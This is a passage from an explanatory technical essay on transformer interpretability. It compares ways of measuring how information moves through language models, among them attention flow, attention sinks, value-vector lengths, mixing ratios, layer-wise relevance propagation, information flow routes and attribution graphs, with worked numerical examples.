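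Rounding can't make two streams at distance m identical if it moves each by less than m/2. Von Strauss uses this to show that if a stream has d numbers, evenly spaced rounding with steps smaller than m/√d can't cause a collision. Llama-3.1-8B has streams of 4,096 numbers, and its closest pair in the last layer was 0.62 apart, so steps below 0.62/64, or about 0.0097, would keep all the tested prompts distinct. This guarantee covers only those prompts. A stored stream has a finite number of bits, so if prompts can be long enough, some of them have to share a stream.

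### Information that a decoder can use

Even when two streams differ, the next layer may be unable to exploit the difference. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to a limited class of decoders, which they call V. Each decoder in V looks at X and assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y. Its loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the value that turned out to be right. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest loss that any decoder in V can reach, and H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without seeing X. The usable information is the difference,

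I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible decoder, this is ordinary mutual information. For a smaller class it can be much less.

The film reviews show how processing can raise usable information. Before the MLP acts, the third stream holds the average of the two words' bits, which is 1/2 for negative reviews and 0 or 1 for positive ones. Its mutual information with the verdict is therefore 1 bit. Let V contain only linear decoders, which multiply the number by a weight, add a constant and convert the result into a probability. This probability can't change direction as the average grows, but the positive reviews are at both ends. A linear decoder therefore does best by answering 50% every time, and the usable information is 0. The MLP then writes the verdict as a single number, 0 or 1. A linear decoder can read that number with as much confidence as we like, so the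 usable information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information with the verdict stays at 1 bit.

Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, because anyone with unlimited computation could decipher it. A reader with limited computation learns almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. The data processing inequality doesn't limit usable information, because such a reader can't do the processing alone.

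To estimate usable information in a language model, researchers train a probe, a small decoder that predicts some fact from a stream. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained a separate linear probe on each layer of Qwen3-4B to predict how many tokens of the answer were still to come as the model solved school mathematics problems. The error was high in the early layers, fell mostly in the middle third of the network, and then levelled off at around 80 tokens. Predictions from the embedding alone were much worse, so the probes were using more than the current token. If arithmetic were exact, almost all of this improvement would be a gain in usability, because the stream would determine the preceding text after very few layers. With rounding, the middle layers may also have retrieved information that had been erased from the stream, and probing can't separate the two effects. A probe trained on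 all layers together had lower error than any single-layer probe, which suggests that some information that is easy to read in one layer is harder to read in the others.

Usable information about one thing can rise while usable information about another falls. For example, a deeper layer may have a clearer record of a word's part of speech in context but a poorer record of which word it is, so a probe on that layer alone may do no better than a probe on the embeddings. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a method for such cases that Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021. They gave one probe both the embedding and the deeper layer, and measured how much it improved on a probe given the embedding alone. By this measure, deeper layers added more than the simple comparison had suggested. Not everything becomes easier to read towards the output, however. *Layer by Layer* (2025) finds that intermediate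 layers can provide excellent representations in several kinds of model.

Much less information can be usable than is present in a stream. *Rep2Text* (2025) trained decoders to reconstruct Wikipedia passages from only the last token's stream at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B. Word overlap with the original, scored out of 1, was about 0.60 for 8-token passages and 0.36 for 64-token passages. The decoders recovered the general topic better than the wording. The theorem implies that the exact stream determines all 64 tokens, but these decoders could not recover them all.

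The model's own MLPs are limited decoders too. *TIDE* (2026) reports that for some pairs of tokens, a one-billion-parameter Llama model keeps the two residual streams close together through nearly all its layers when the sentences differ only in that token. If two streams are a distance δ apart, and an MLP's output can change at most L times as fast as its input, the outputs can't differ by more than Lδ. The MLP will fail at any task that requires a larger difference between its outputs for the two tokens.

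### Writing the negative

Layers can't delete anything from a residual stream, but a component can add the negative of something that is already there.

In GELU-4L, a small language model, a head in the first layer writes a vector that later heads largely remove. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) found that six of the eight heads in one later layer wrote in the opposite direction and together erased 90.7% of the vector. After that layer's attention, the stream's component along the vector's direction was 0.12 times what the first head had written. When the researchers kept the first head's output out of the six heads' value vectors, this figure was 0.91, so the erasure depended on those heads reading the first head's output.

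*Copy Suppression* examines one of the two GPT-2 small heads that lower the logits of names in the Mary-and-John task. This head suppresses much more than names. In the text "All's fair in love and", earlier components raise the logit of "love" because the word has already appeared. The head's query reflects this prediction and matches the key at "love", so the head attends there and writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

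Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "love" with a logit of 5 and "war" with a logit of 4. The probability of "war" is then 27%. If the head subtracts 3 from the logit of "love", the probability of "war" rises to 88%. The head has added a vector to the stream, but the logit of "love" has fallen from 5 to 2.

The researchers checked both halves of the mechanism in the head's weights. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most when the head attended to it. When they built a query from the prediction of one token, that token's own key was the best match in the vocabulary in 95.7% of cases. After they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions for web text. This is strong evidence for one head in one small model. Pythia models have similar but weaker heads, and the researchers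 say they don't understand the mechanism in detail in larger models.

A head that writes the negative of an entry doesn't necessarily destroy information. If later heads erase 88% of an entry that stores a coin toss as +1 or −1, the sign of the remainder still gives the result. Only a perfect cancellation would lose the bit, and by the injectivity theorem, this has probability zero with exact numbers. With rounded numbers, a small enough remainder disappears, but other positions may still hold the bit.

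Such a cancellation can occur in the third stream of the film-review model. After the MLP has written the verdict, a later component can write the negative of the average, leaving only the verdict. The average carried 1.5 bits about the two words and the verdict carries 1, so half a bit is lost. But the information about the verdict that a linear decoder can use increases from 0 bits to 1.

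## Does an attention weight measure how much is sent?

The copy suppression head in GPT-2 small puts a high attention weight on "love" and then writes a vector that makes "love" a less likely next word. The weight shows where the head reads, but the value vector determines the size and direction of what it adds. Attention flow uses only the weights as capacities. This choice should be tested separately from the conservation rule, because we could keep the rule and use different capacities.

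### Weight times length

A position with an attention weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09 to the receiving position's stream. A position with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.2. The attention graph gives the first position nine times the capacity of the second, even though the vector it adds is less than half as long.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) measured these weighted lengths in BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. BERT's input contains one special token at the start and another after each paragraph. These special tokens, commas and full stops received large attention weights, but their weighted vectors were generally short. For the paragraph separator, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of the unweighted vector was −0.69, so vectors with higher weights tended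 to be shorter. The correlation was −0.34 for the start token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for all other tokens.

Among ordinary words, the lengths of the value vectors vary but don't systematically cancel the attention weights. A vector's length typically differed from its head's average by about 22%, and in the most variable head the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. Rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency. BERT therefore seems to reduce the influence of common words through their value vectors, which an attention graph doesn't show.

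### Heads that rest on the first token

Many text generators give most of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever it is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named such tokens attention sinks. They attributed the sinks to the softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when no token is relevant. The head must still put the spare weight on some token, and the first is the only one that every position can attend to. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found good evidence for this explanation when they trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights need not sum to 1, and no sinks appeared.

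Sinks are normal in large models. Gu and colleagues counted the heads that gave the first token an average weight above 0.3, and found 77% in GPT-2 XL, 92% in Llama 2 7B and 99% in Llama 3 8B. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter threshold of 0.8, which 46% of heads passed in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. The 405B model's average weight on the first token, across all its heads, is therefore at least 0.62.

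The value vectors at these positions are short. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) compared the length of the first token's value vector with that of a typical one in the same head. In five open models, the median ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much positions mix. Each layer mixes the streams somewhat, and many layers of strong mixing would make them hard to tell apart. A head that attends mainly to a token with a short value vector leaves the stream nearly unchanged. For example, one head in Gemma 7B attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends mainly to the start token, which has the shortest value vector.

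To test the argument, they changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through Gemma 7B's streams. It spread much further when they removed the start token. Some of this difference may come from running the model without a token it relies on. When they removed the start token from a small model that had always seen one in training, its loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. They also found that models trained on longer texts develop more sinks, which fits the argument and doesn't depend on removing the start token.

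Attention flow can greatly overstate how much content a sink sends. Suppose every position in a text generator puts 0.8 of its attention on token 1 and the rest on itself. After the residual step, each later position has a connection of capacity 0.4 from position 1 and one of capacity 0.6 from its own stream. In a three-layer network, the flow from token 1 to the last position is 1.0, the maximum possible, while the flow from the last token to that position is 0.6. But if token 1's value vectors are all zero, the last position's stream contains nothing from token 1. A sink could therefore help explain the large flow that Metzger and colleagues found from GPT-2's first token, even if that token delivered almost nothing.

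Some sinks send more than a negligible amount. If a sink has a weight of 0.8 and its value vector is 0.05 times the usual length, it adds 0.04, while the other positions together add at most 0.2. If its value vector is 0.30 times the usual length, the sink adds 0.24, which is more than all the others combined. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. The weight alone doesn't distinguish such a sink from one that sends almost nothing.

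### Vectors that oppose each other

Length isn't enough either, because vectors can cancel. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on a sink whose value is −0.1 in some coordinate, and a weight of 0.2 on a word whose value in that coordinate is 1. The output is −0.08 + 0.2 = 0.12. Dividing each part by the total gives the word a share of 1.67 and the sink a share of −0.67. The shares sum to 1, but no attention graph can represent the sink's share, because a capacity can't be negative.

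*Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) measures contributions by projecting each weighted value vector onto the direction of the attention layer's output and dividing by the output's length. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 5.5% of the variance in these contributions, or 44.9% when the first token was excluded. Multiplying the weight by the value vector's length raised the latter figure to 57.9%. Multiplying it instead by the vector's alignment with the output gave 83.4%, so direction matters more than length for ordinary tokens.

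They also set the value vectors of high-scoring tokens to zero in every layer and measured how much worse four models predicted text. Predictions worsened most when the tokens were chosen by contribution weight, less when they were chosen by length-weighted attention, and least when they were chosen by raw attention. They left sinks out of this comparison because removing sinks does disproportionate harm.

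Sinks tend to point slightly away from the other tokens' value vectors. Mudarisov and colleagues measured typical cosine similarities of −0.1 to −0.2. Cunningham and Muça Cirone propose that the sink cancels a drift that would otherwise build up from many small weights on other tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, predictions got steadily worse as they shrank the sink's value vectors towards zero. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports instead that setting the first token's value to zero worsens performance very little. The measurements may still agree, since predictions can get steadily worse by a small amount, but the interpretations differ.

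### How much of a stream a layer replaces

Abnar and Zuidema's residual step takes half of each position's content from its own stream and half from attention. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured the actual proportions. They split each updated stream into the part from other positions and the part from the position itself, whether through the residual connection or through attention to itself. The mixing ratio is the length of the first part divided by the sum of the two lengths.

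| Model | Average mixing ratio assumed by attention flow | Average measured ratio | Measured range |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 48.6% | 18.8% | 1.3% to 61.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | 47.9% | 16.2% | 1.5% to 73.4% |

The assumed ratios are slightly below 50% because positions also attend to themselves. The measured ratios are much lower, mainly because the residual connection carries far longer vectors than attention produces. Models with fewer layers mixed more per layer (37% in BERT-tiny, 15% in BERT-large). In the middle and later layers, BERT also mixed relatively more context into the blanks it had to fill in, so no single ratio would suit every position.

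The error matters more for rollout, which multiplies the weights along a path, than for attention flow, which takes the smallest weight. For the path that stays at one position through all 12 layers of BERT-base, using the assumed ratio in every layer gives a rollout product of 0.514¹², or about 0.0003. Using the measured average gives 0.812¹², or about 0.08, which is over 200 times as large. The path's flow value rises only from 0.51 to 0.81.

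*GlobEnc* (2022) kept the raw attention weights but replaced the fixed ratio of one half with a measured ratio that varied from case to case, and the token scores improved greatly. In a related comparison using length-based scores, a fixed ratio of one half still worked better than ignoring the residual connection.

These measurements come from encoders, and the numbers may not carry over to text generators. But a head that attends mostly to a token with a short value vector adds little to the stream, so we should expect a model with many attention sinks to keep well over half of each stream in many layers.

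A mixing ratio of 16% describes how far attention moved the stream. It doesn't mean that 16% of the information came from other positions, because a vector's length doesn't determine how many bits it carries.

### Heads that don't read each other

Averaging attention weights over heads can hide a specialised head, and it is especially misleading when the other heads put their weight on a sink. If eleven of a layer's twelve heads put all their weight on a first token whose value vectors are close to zero, and the twelfth puts all its weight on "key", nearly everything the layer adds comes from "key", even though the average weight on "key" is only 0.08.

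A path through the graph can also join heads that don't communicate. Suppose each layer has two heads. In the first layer, one head at position 2 puts all its weight on token 1 and writes that token's content into the first coordinate of the stream. In the second layer, one head at position 3 puts all its weight on position 2, but its value matrix uses only the second coordinate. The other heads put no weight on these edges. Each edge then has an average weight of 0.5 and a capacity of 0.25, so the path from token 1 through position 2 to position 3 carries a flow of 0.25, even though none of token 1's content travels along it.

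This can happen because a head reads only a small part of a stream. In GPT-2 small, a stream has 768 numbers and a value vector has 64, so the stream can change in many directions without changing a given head's value vector. Keeping a separate edge for each head would not solve this if the edges still met at a single node for the whole stream, since flow that entered through one head could leave through any other.

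*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) includes the missing factor. It describes a stream as a sum of "features", which are directions that an auxiliary network has learned to pick out and that researchers label by the texts in which they are active. To measure how much one feature contributes to another through a particular head, the paper multiplies the attention weight by a number for how well the head's value and output matrices turn the first feature into the second. If these matrices filter out the first feature, the number is zero whatever the attention weight, and it can also be negative.

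The number of possible sequences of heads grows exponentially with depth. With 12 heads per layer, there are 144 sequences through two layers and almost 3 million through six. Kamath and colleagues avoid having to count them by identifying the features again after every layer, so that each connection spans only one layer.

### Information that decides where a head looks

The problems so far concern what a head collects from the positions it attends to. The queries and keys also carry information, and they determine the attention weights.

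Suppose a head reads two positions. Position 1 holds either A or B, and its score is +10 for A and −10 for B. A rival position always scores 0. When position 1 holds B, the softmax gives it a weight of

e⁻¹⁰ / (e⁻¹⁰ + 1) ≈ 0.00005,

and the output is almost exactly the rival's value vector. When position 1 holds A, its weight is about 0.99995, and the output is almost exactly its own value vector.

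A token can influence the output even when its flow on a given input is near zero. When token 1 is B, the flow from it in a single layer is about 0.00002, but changing B to A replaces almost the whole output.

Deleting token 1 from the text with B doesn't reveal the influence either, because the rival's weight only rises from 0.99995 to 1. A small change to the score also doesn't reveal it, because the weight w changes at a rate of w(1 − w) per unit of score, which here is again about 0.00005. The score has to rise by about 10 before the two weights are equal, so we would have to try A, or something like it, to see the effect.

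A token can even influence the output without sending anything. Suppose position 1's value vector is zero for both A and B, and the rival's is a fixed non-zero vector. The output is almost the rival's vector when position 1 holds B, and almost zero when it holds A. If A and B are equally likely, the output carries 1 bit about token 1, even though position 1 adds nothing to the stream in either case.

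Attention sinks act similarly. Fu and colleagues show that if a sink's value is zero, a head's output equals what it would be if the head attended only to the other tokens, multiplied by 1 minus the sink's weight. The sink's weight therefore gates the rest of the head's output. When the sink is the first token, it is often the same marker in every text, so the gate depends mainly on the reader's query and the other tokens' keys.

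Removing the sink can ruin a model's predictions. Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on a book with only the most recent 1,024 tokens in memory, so the first tokens dropped out. The model's perplexity was 5,158, meaning it was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 5,158 equally likely tokens. When they kept the first four tokens and 1,020 recent ones, perplexity was 5.40. It was 5.60 when they replaced those four tokens with line breaks, so the original words hardly mattered. If a sink holds 0.9 of a head's attention, removing it multiplies every other weight by 10.

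Some newer models have a separate gate. OpenAI's GPT-OSS adds a learned number to the softmax's total, which takes up attention without any value vector, so the weights on tokens can sum to much less than 1. Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained with query-dependent gates have no attention sink, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that sinks disappear once models have an explicit gate. In such models, an attention graph built from weights alone avoids the sinks but leaves out the gate, so it can show a weight of 1 on a token even when the head passes on almost none of that token's value.

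### Explaining the scores

Researchers have begun to break down attention scores to find out why a head attends to a token. A score, before the softmax, is the product of the stream at the attending token, a fixed matrix, and the stream at the token it attends to. If each stream is a sum of two features, the score is a sum of four terms, one for each pair. Kamath and colleagues calculate these terms and rank them by size.

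Their earlier method froze the attention weights. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "Sally" because it had read the token "Sally". This explains what the model copied but not why it copied from that token. The new method showed that the attention heads involved attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

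To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads and removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the "Sally" token, but only where those heads computed their attention scores. This left the heads' value vectors for "Sally" intact, yet the model stopped answering "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead. The researchers needed fewer than half as many heads when they held the other heads' attention weights fixed, probably because those other heads otherwise compensated, as in self-repair after an ablation.

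A second case shows how averaging over heads can hide the deciding step. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. For both questions, heads at the colour word attend to "banana" and collect rather similar features from it, but one set of heads does this when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" in only these heads' queries, attention shifted from the first set to the second and the answer changed to "No".

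If there were just one head of each kind, with weights on "banana" of 1 and 0 for yellow and 0 and 1 for red, the average weight would be 0.5 in both cases, so the flow would be the same for opposite answers.

The method explains scores better than weights, as Kamath and colleagues acknowledge. A position's weight depends on how its score compares with the others, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged. A pair of features can therefore contribute a large term to one score and have no effect on the weights, if the other scores contain the same term. The researchers can find what lowered the scores of other positions, but only by looking for it by hand.

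Other groups are working on the same problem. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the small set of directions that one component writes and a later head uses to compute where it attends. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space shared by queries and keys into parts with a recognisable meaning, such as a word's category.

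### Better capacities

A defender of flow methods can reply that these methods don't require raw weights. We could multiply each weight by the length of its value vector, which would give most sinks a small capacity. We could also multiply it by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that weight, as some later flow scores do. This gradient measures how much the prediction would change if the head took slightly more of the value vector. It is zero if the value vector is zero, and it depends on the vector's direction as well as its length. Measured mixing ratios can also replace the fixed half.

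These changes largely correct the error about size, but not the one about routing. When position 1 holds B, its weight is about 0.00005, so multiplying by the length of its value vector still gives a tiny number unless that vector is extremely long. The gradient describes the effect of reading more of B's value vector, but the head would read A's after the change. Freezing the attention weights excludes this influence, which comes from a change in the weights.

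Correcting for value-vector length can even make the result worse. In the example where position 1's value vector is always zero, position 1 gets a raw weight of 0.99995 when the text contains A. That weight correctly marks position 1 as important, because it leaves almost no weight for the rival, but the length-weighted capacity is zero. The correction can also understate the importance of sinks. They may add little to a stream, but removing them from memory ruined Llama-2-13B's predictions.

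We could instead set the capacity to the highest weight that position 1 would receive across all the tokens it might hold. That capacity would be close to 1 for both A and B. But to find it, we would have to run the model with the replacement tokens, and we could then observe directly how the output changes.

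## Which quantities do add up in a residual stream?

Unlike attention and information, the vectors in a residual stream add up from layer to layer. In models that rescale only the copy of the stream that each layer reads, the final stream at a position is exactly the sum of the token's embedding and every update the layers added there. Ignoring biases (constant offsets), this sum has 158 terms in GPT-2 small, which are the outputs of 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, plus the token and position vectors.

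### The terms of a logit

To compute a word's logit, the model rescales the final stream and takes its dot product with a vector for that word. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so if we fix the scale at its value on this input, each term in the stream's sum contributes a number, and these numbers add up to the logit.

Components' contributions to a logit are safer to report than their shares of it. If three components contribute +5, −3 and +1 to the logit of "Mary", the logit is 3 and their shares are 167%, −100% and 33%. If the second contribution were −5.9, the logit would be 0.1 and the first component's share would be 5,000%, although it wrote the same vector as before.

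Even the contributions can mislead when one component cancels another's output, as later heads do in GELU-4L. An early head can then have a large contribution and later heads large opposite ones, although these add up to very little.

A contribution to a logit may also have no effect on the prediction, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. If the third component adds 1 to every word's logit, it raises the logit of "Mary" without making "Mary" more probable. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by studying the difference between two names' logits, which also splits exactly into terms.

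Treating the scale as fixed can give the wrong answer when we ask what would happen without a term. Suppose the stream has two entries, the last step divides it by its length, and the logit is 5 times the first entry of the result. Three components write 5, −3 and 1 to the first entry, and a fourth writes 4 to the second. The stream is (3, 4), with a length of 5, so the contributions are again +5, −3 and +1. If we remove the −3 and keep the scale fixed, the logit should be 6. But removing it changes the stream to (6, 4), which has a length of 7.2, so the logit is actually 4.2, even if no other component responds to the change.

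The sum covers only what components wrote at the final position. In "red kite blue jay red", the induction head's copy of "kite" is one term in the sum. The previous-token head wrote "red" into the stream at position 2, so that update isn't a term, although the prediction depends on it. To credit earlier positions, we have to keep dividing the score, layer by layer, back to the input.

### Dividing a score by rule

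Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) calculates a quantity that adds up, called relevance. Bach and colleagues designed the method in 2015 to calculate how much each pixel contributed to an image classifier's prediction, as *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) recounts. LRP uses the output score, such as a logit, as the output's relevance. It then passes relevance back one layer at a time, requiring the total to be the same in every layer.

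In a layer that only adds up weighted inputs, the basic rule divides each output's relevance among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron's value of 3 comes from contributions of +5, −3 and +1, and the neuron has a relevance of 6, its inputs get 10, −6 and 2. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) proves that this rule conserves relevance. The fractions for each output sum to 1, so the total relevance of the inputs equals the total relevance of the outputs. The whole network conserves relevance if every step does.

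The rule can produce very large numbers when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of +5, −3 and −1.9, the neuron's value is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 becomes 50, −30 and −19, which still sum to 1. Most implementations add a small stabilising number to the divisor. If that number were 0.1, the inputs would get 25, −15 and −9.5, and half the relevance would disappear. Nishankar and colleagues use one millionth, which matters only when the cancellation is almost perfect.

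Conservation also doesn't determine how relevance is divided among the inputs. Nishankar and colleagues increase the positive weights by a quarter before they calculate the proportions, which makes their maps of image pixels less noisy. If the inputs are positive, a relevance of 3 that would have split into 5, −3 and 1 then splits into 4.17, −2 and 0.83. A stricter variant counts only positive contributions and gives 2.5, 0 and 0.5. All three divisions add up to 3, so we can't use conservation to choose between them.

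### What attention and normalisation do to the sum

One simple way to apply the basic rule is to multiply each input by its gradient, the rate at which the score changes with that input. In layers that compute weighted sums without biases, these products have the same total before and after the layer. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) showed in *XAI for Transformers* that attention and layer normalisation do not preserve this total.

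Attention multiplies a weight by a value, and both depend on the input. Suppose the weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, so their product has a relevance of 2. The weight times its gradient is 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the value times its gradient is 4 × 0.5 = 2, which adds up to 4. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) prove that the standard rule always doubles relevance at this step. They halve both amounts, which restores the total to 2. The Shapley division gives the same equal split, because neither factor produces anything without the other.

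Normalisation has the opposite effect. Summed over all inputs, input times gradient measures how the score responds when every input grows by the same percentage. Normalisation removes precisely that kind of change, so almost nothing is left. Ali and colleagues derive the fraction of relevance that survives as

1 − Var / (Var + ε),

where Var is the variance of the inputs and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the variance is 1 and ε is one millionth, about one millionth of the relevance gets through.

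Ali and colleagues restore conservation by treating the attention weights and the normalisation's divisor as constants. Attention and normalisation then become weighted sums, for which the basic rule works, but the scores leave out a token's influence through queries and keys. On a sentiment classifier and a handwritten-digit classifier, the corrected input scores added up to nearly the output score, and biases probably caused the small gaps. For the digits, the sum of the uncorrected scores was almost anticorrelated with the output.

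They also tested whether the corrected scores rank words better. They blanked out all the words in short film reviews, restored them in order of relevance, and averaged the probability of the correct verdict as the words were restored. The average was 0.847 without corrections, 0.855 with attention weights held constant, 0.907 with the normalisation divisor held constant, and 0.908 with both. Nearly all the gain came from the normalisation correction.

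Achtibat and colleagues also pass relevance back through the softmax so that the queries and keys get credit. But a softmax over N scores of zero still gives each position a weight of 1/N, which can't be attributed to any score. They assign that amount to a hidden bias term and count it in the total, although it doesn't reach the input.

The hidden bias term can absorb nearly all the relevance. Suppose a head reads two positions with scores of 2 and 0, and the first attention weight has a relevance of 1. Under their rule, the first score gets 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second gets nothing, so the bias absorbs 0.76. With scores of 10 and 0, less than a thousandth of the relevance reaches the scores. So even this method gives almost no credit for routing when a head puts nearly all its attention on one position.

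Forcing all the relevance back onto the scores is worse. In one example, Llama 2 7B was asked how high an Everest expedition climbed. Two strict versions produced relevances as large as 10¹⁵, while Achtibat and colleagues' method gave values between −4 and 4. The strict versions can assign relevance to a score of zero, which the next step then divides by.

Achtibat and colleagues' method, whose softmax rule conserves relevance less strictly, also ranked tokens better than Ali and colleagues' method. Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens with zeros, starting either with the most relevant or with the least relevant, and measured the gap between the resulting logits. On next-word prediction for Wikipedia text, the gap was 10.93 for their method and 7.85 for Ali and colleagues' method. The two methods also treat some other parts of the network differently, so the softmax rule may not explain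 the whole improvement. In vision transformers, Nishankar and colleagues found that the softmax rule kept only 0.29 of the relevance, while holding attention weights constant kept 0.82. However, the softmax rule located objects better in one model.

It is easy to miss when relevance isn't conserved. When Nishankar and colleagues extended earlier rules to five image models with more complex layers, the total relevance fell to exactly zero or grew several times over, but the maps still pointed to the right object. The total can also fall short because researchers leave out part of the input. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that when a model adds position vectors to its tokens, the relevances add up only if we also count the share that belongs to position. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of LRP for transformers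 skipped the MLPs.

Even when relevance values add up exactly, they divide up a score rather than information. For example, if a score depends on four equally weighted copies of a fair coin toss, each copy gets a quarter of the relevance, although each carries the full bit of information.

A word can also have a relevance of zero and still affect the verdict. In the film-review model, "not good" has a = 1 and b = 0. The MLP's correction term is zero, so the verdict of 1 comes entirely from a. "Not" gets a relevance of 1 and "good" gets 0, yet changing "good" to "bad" would reverse the verdict. "Good" gets 0 only because the model happens to store it as 0. If the model stored "good" as −1 and its weights were adjusted to match, "good" would get −0.5 and a constant bias would get +0.5.

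### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita divide up the stream itself instead of an output score. At each node of their graph, several vectors add up to a stream y. One is the stream from before the update, and the others come from an MLP or from a particular head reading a particular position. To separate the heads' contributions, the method holds the attention weights fixed and replaces layer normalisation with a linear step. The importance of each vector z depends on how close it is to the sum:

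proximity = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖),

where ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing each proximity by their total gives shares that sum to 1.

For contributions of +5, −3 and +1, the sum is 3. The +5 and the +1 are each 2 away from the sum, so each has a proximity of 1. The −3 is 6 away, so its proximity is 0.

| Rule | +5 | −3 | +1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution | 5 | −3 | 1 | 3 |
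| Relevance, positive weights raised by a quarter | 4.17 | −2 | 0.83 | 3 |
| Relevance, positive contributions only | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Importance in information flow routes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Importance drops as much when a vector overshoots the sum as when it falls short. A component whose vector points against the stream gets an importance of exactly zero, so this measure can miss a head that suppresses a wrong answer.

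Importance also depends on how finely we divide the network. If the +5 came from five parts that contribute +1 each, every positive part would have a proximity of 1, and the five together would have an importance of 5/6 instead of 1/2. Ferrando and Voita point out that MLPs generally score higher than heads because the method splits an attention layer into heads but keeps each MLP whole.

To extract the routes behind a prediction, the algorithm starts at the final stream and keeps every incoming edge whose importance exceeds a threshold. It then does the same at each node it reaches, back to the input. It doesn't multiply importances along a path, so with a threshold of 0.04 it keeps a chain of three edges with an importance of 0.05 each, even though their product is about 0.0001. The importances add up at each node, but they don't divide the prediction among the input tokens.

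In GPT-2 small, the routes for the Mary-and-John sentences consisted largely of heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified by replacing components' outputs. The routes also included several heads that were active in almost every sentence. Those heads dropped out when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for similar sentences with three different names, which suggests that they are not specific to this task. The method took 5 seconds for 50 sentences, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search that replaces outputs one by one.

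The method is fast because it runs the model only once per sentence, but this also means it doesn't measure what happens when a component changes. The results of replacement experiments, however, depend on the comparison text. Ferrando and Voita illustrate this with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 45. If the year in the comparison sentence ends in 01, the heads that compare the numbers look equally important in both sentences, since the model still has to find a larger number. If the year ends in 00, they become less important.

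### Attribution graphs

Heads and MLPs are large components, and an MLP's contribution doesn't show what the MLP responded to. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., Anthropic, 2025) divides the network more finely by replacing the MLPs with a more interpretable substitute. It then draws an "attribution graph" of the resulting model's computation on one prompt.

The substitute builds on the transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda describe as a wider layer trained to imitate an MLP while activating only a few of its own units at a time. Each unit is a feature. In *Circuit Tracing*, a feature reads from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs.

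*Paper of the Day*, a reader's summary of the work, explains that the effects add up because the method freezes the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values on the prompt. This makes each feature's effect on a later one linear. For example, a feature's input of 3.2 might be the sum of 3 from one earlier feature, −1 from another, 0.5 from a token's embedding and 0.7 from an "error node", which represents the difference between an MLP's output and its substitute's output.

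With error nodes included, the sums match the original model on that prompt. But they would also match if the substitute had learned nothing, because the error nodes would then contain the MLPs' entire output. The match therefore doesn't measure how much the features explain. The graph also can't show what causes an error node. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, an online summary, reports that the largest substitute matched the original model's most likely next token on only 50% of prompts.

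Freezing attention also leaves out why a head attended where it did, a gap that Kamath and colleagues' later method addresses. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, have since replicated and extended attribution graphs.

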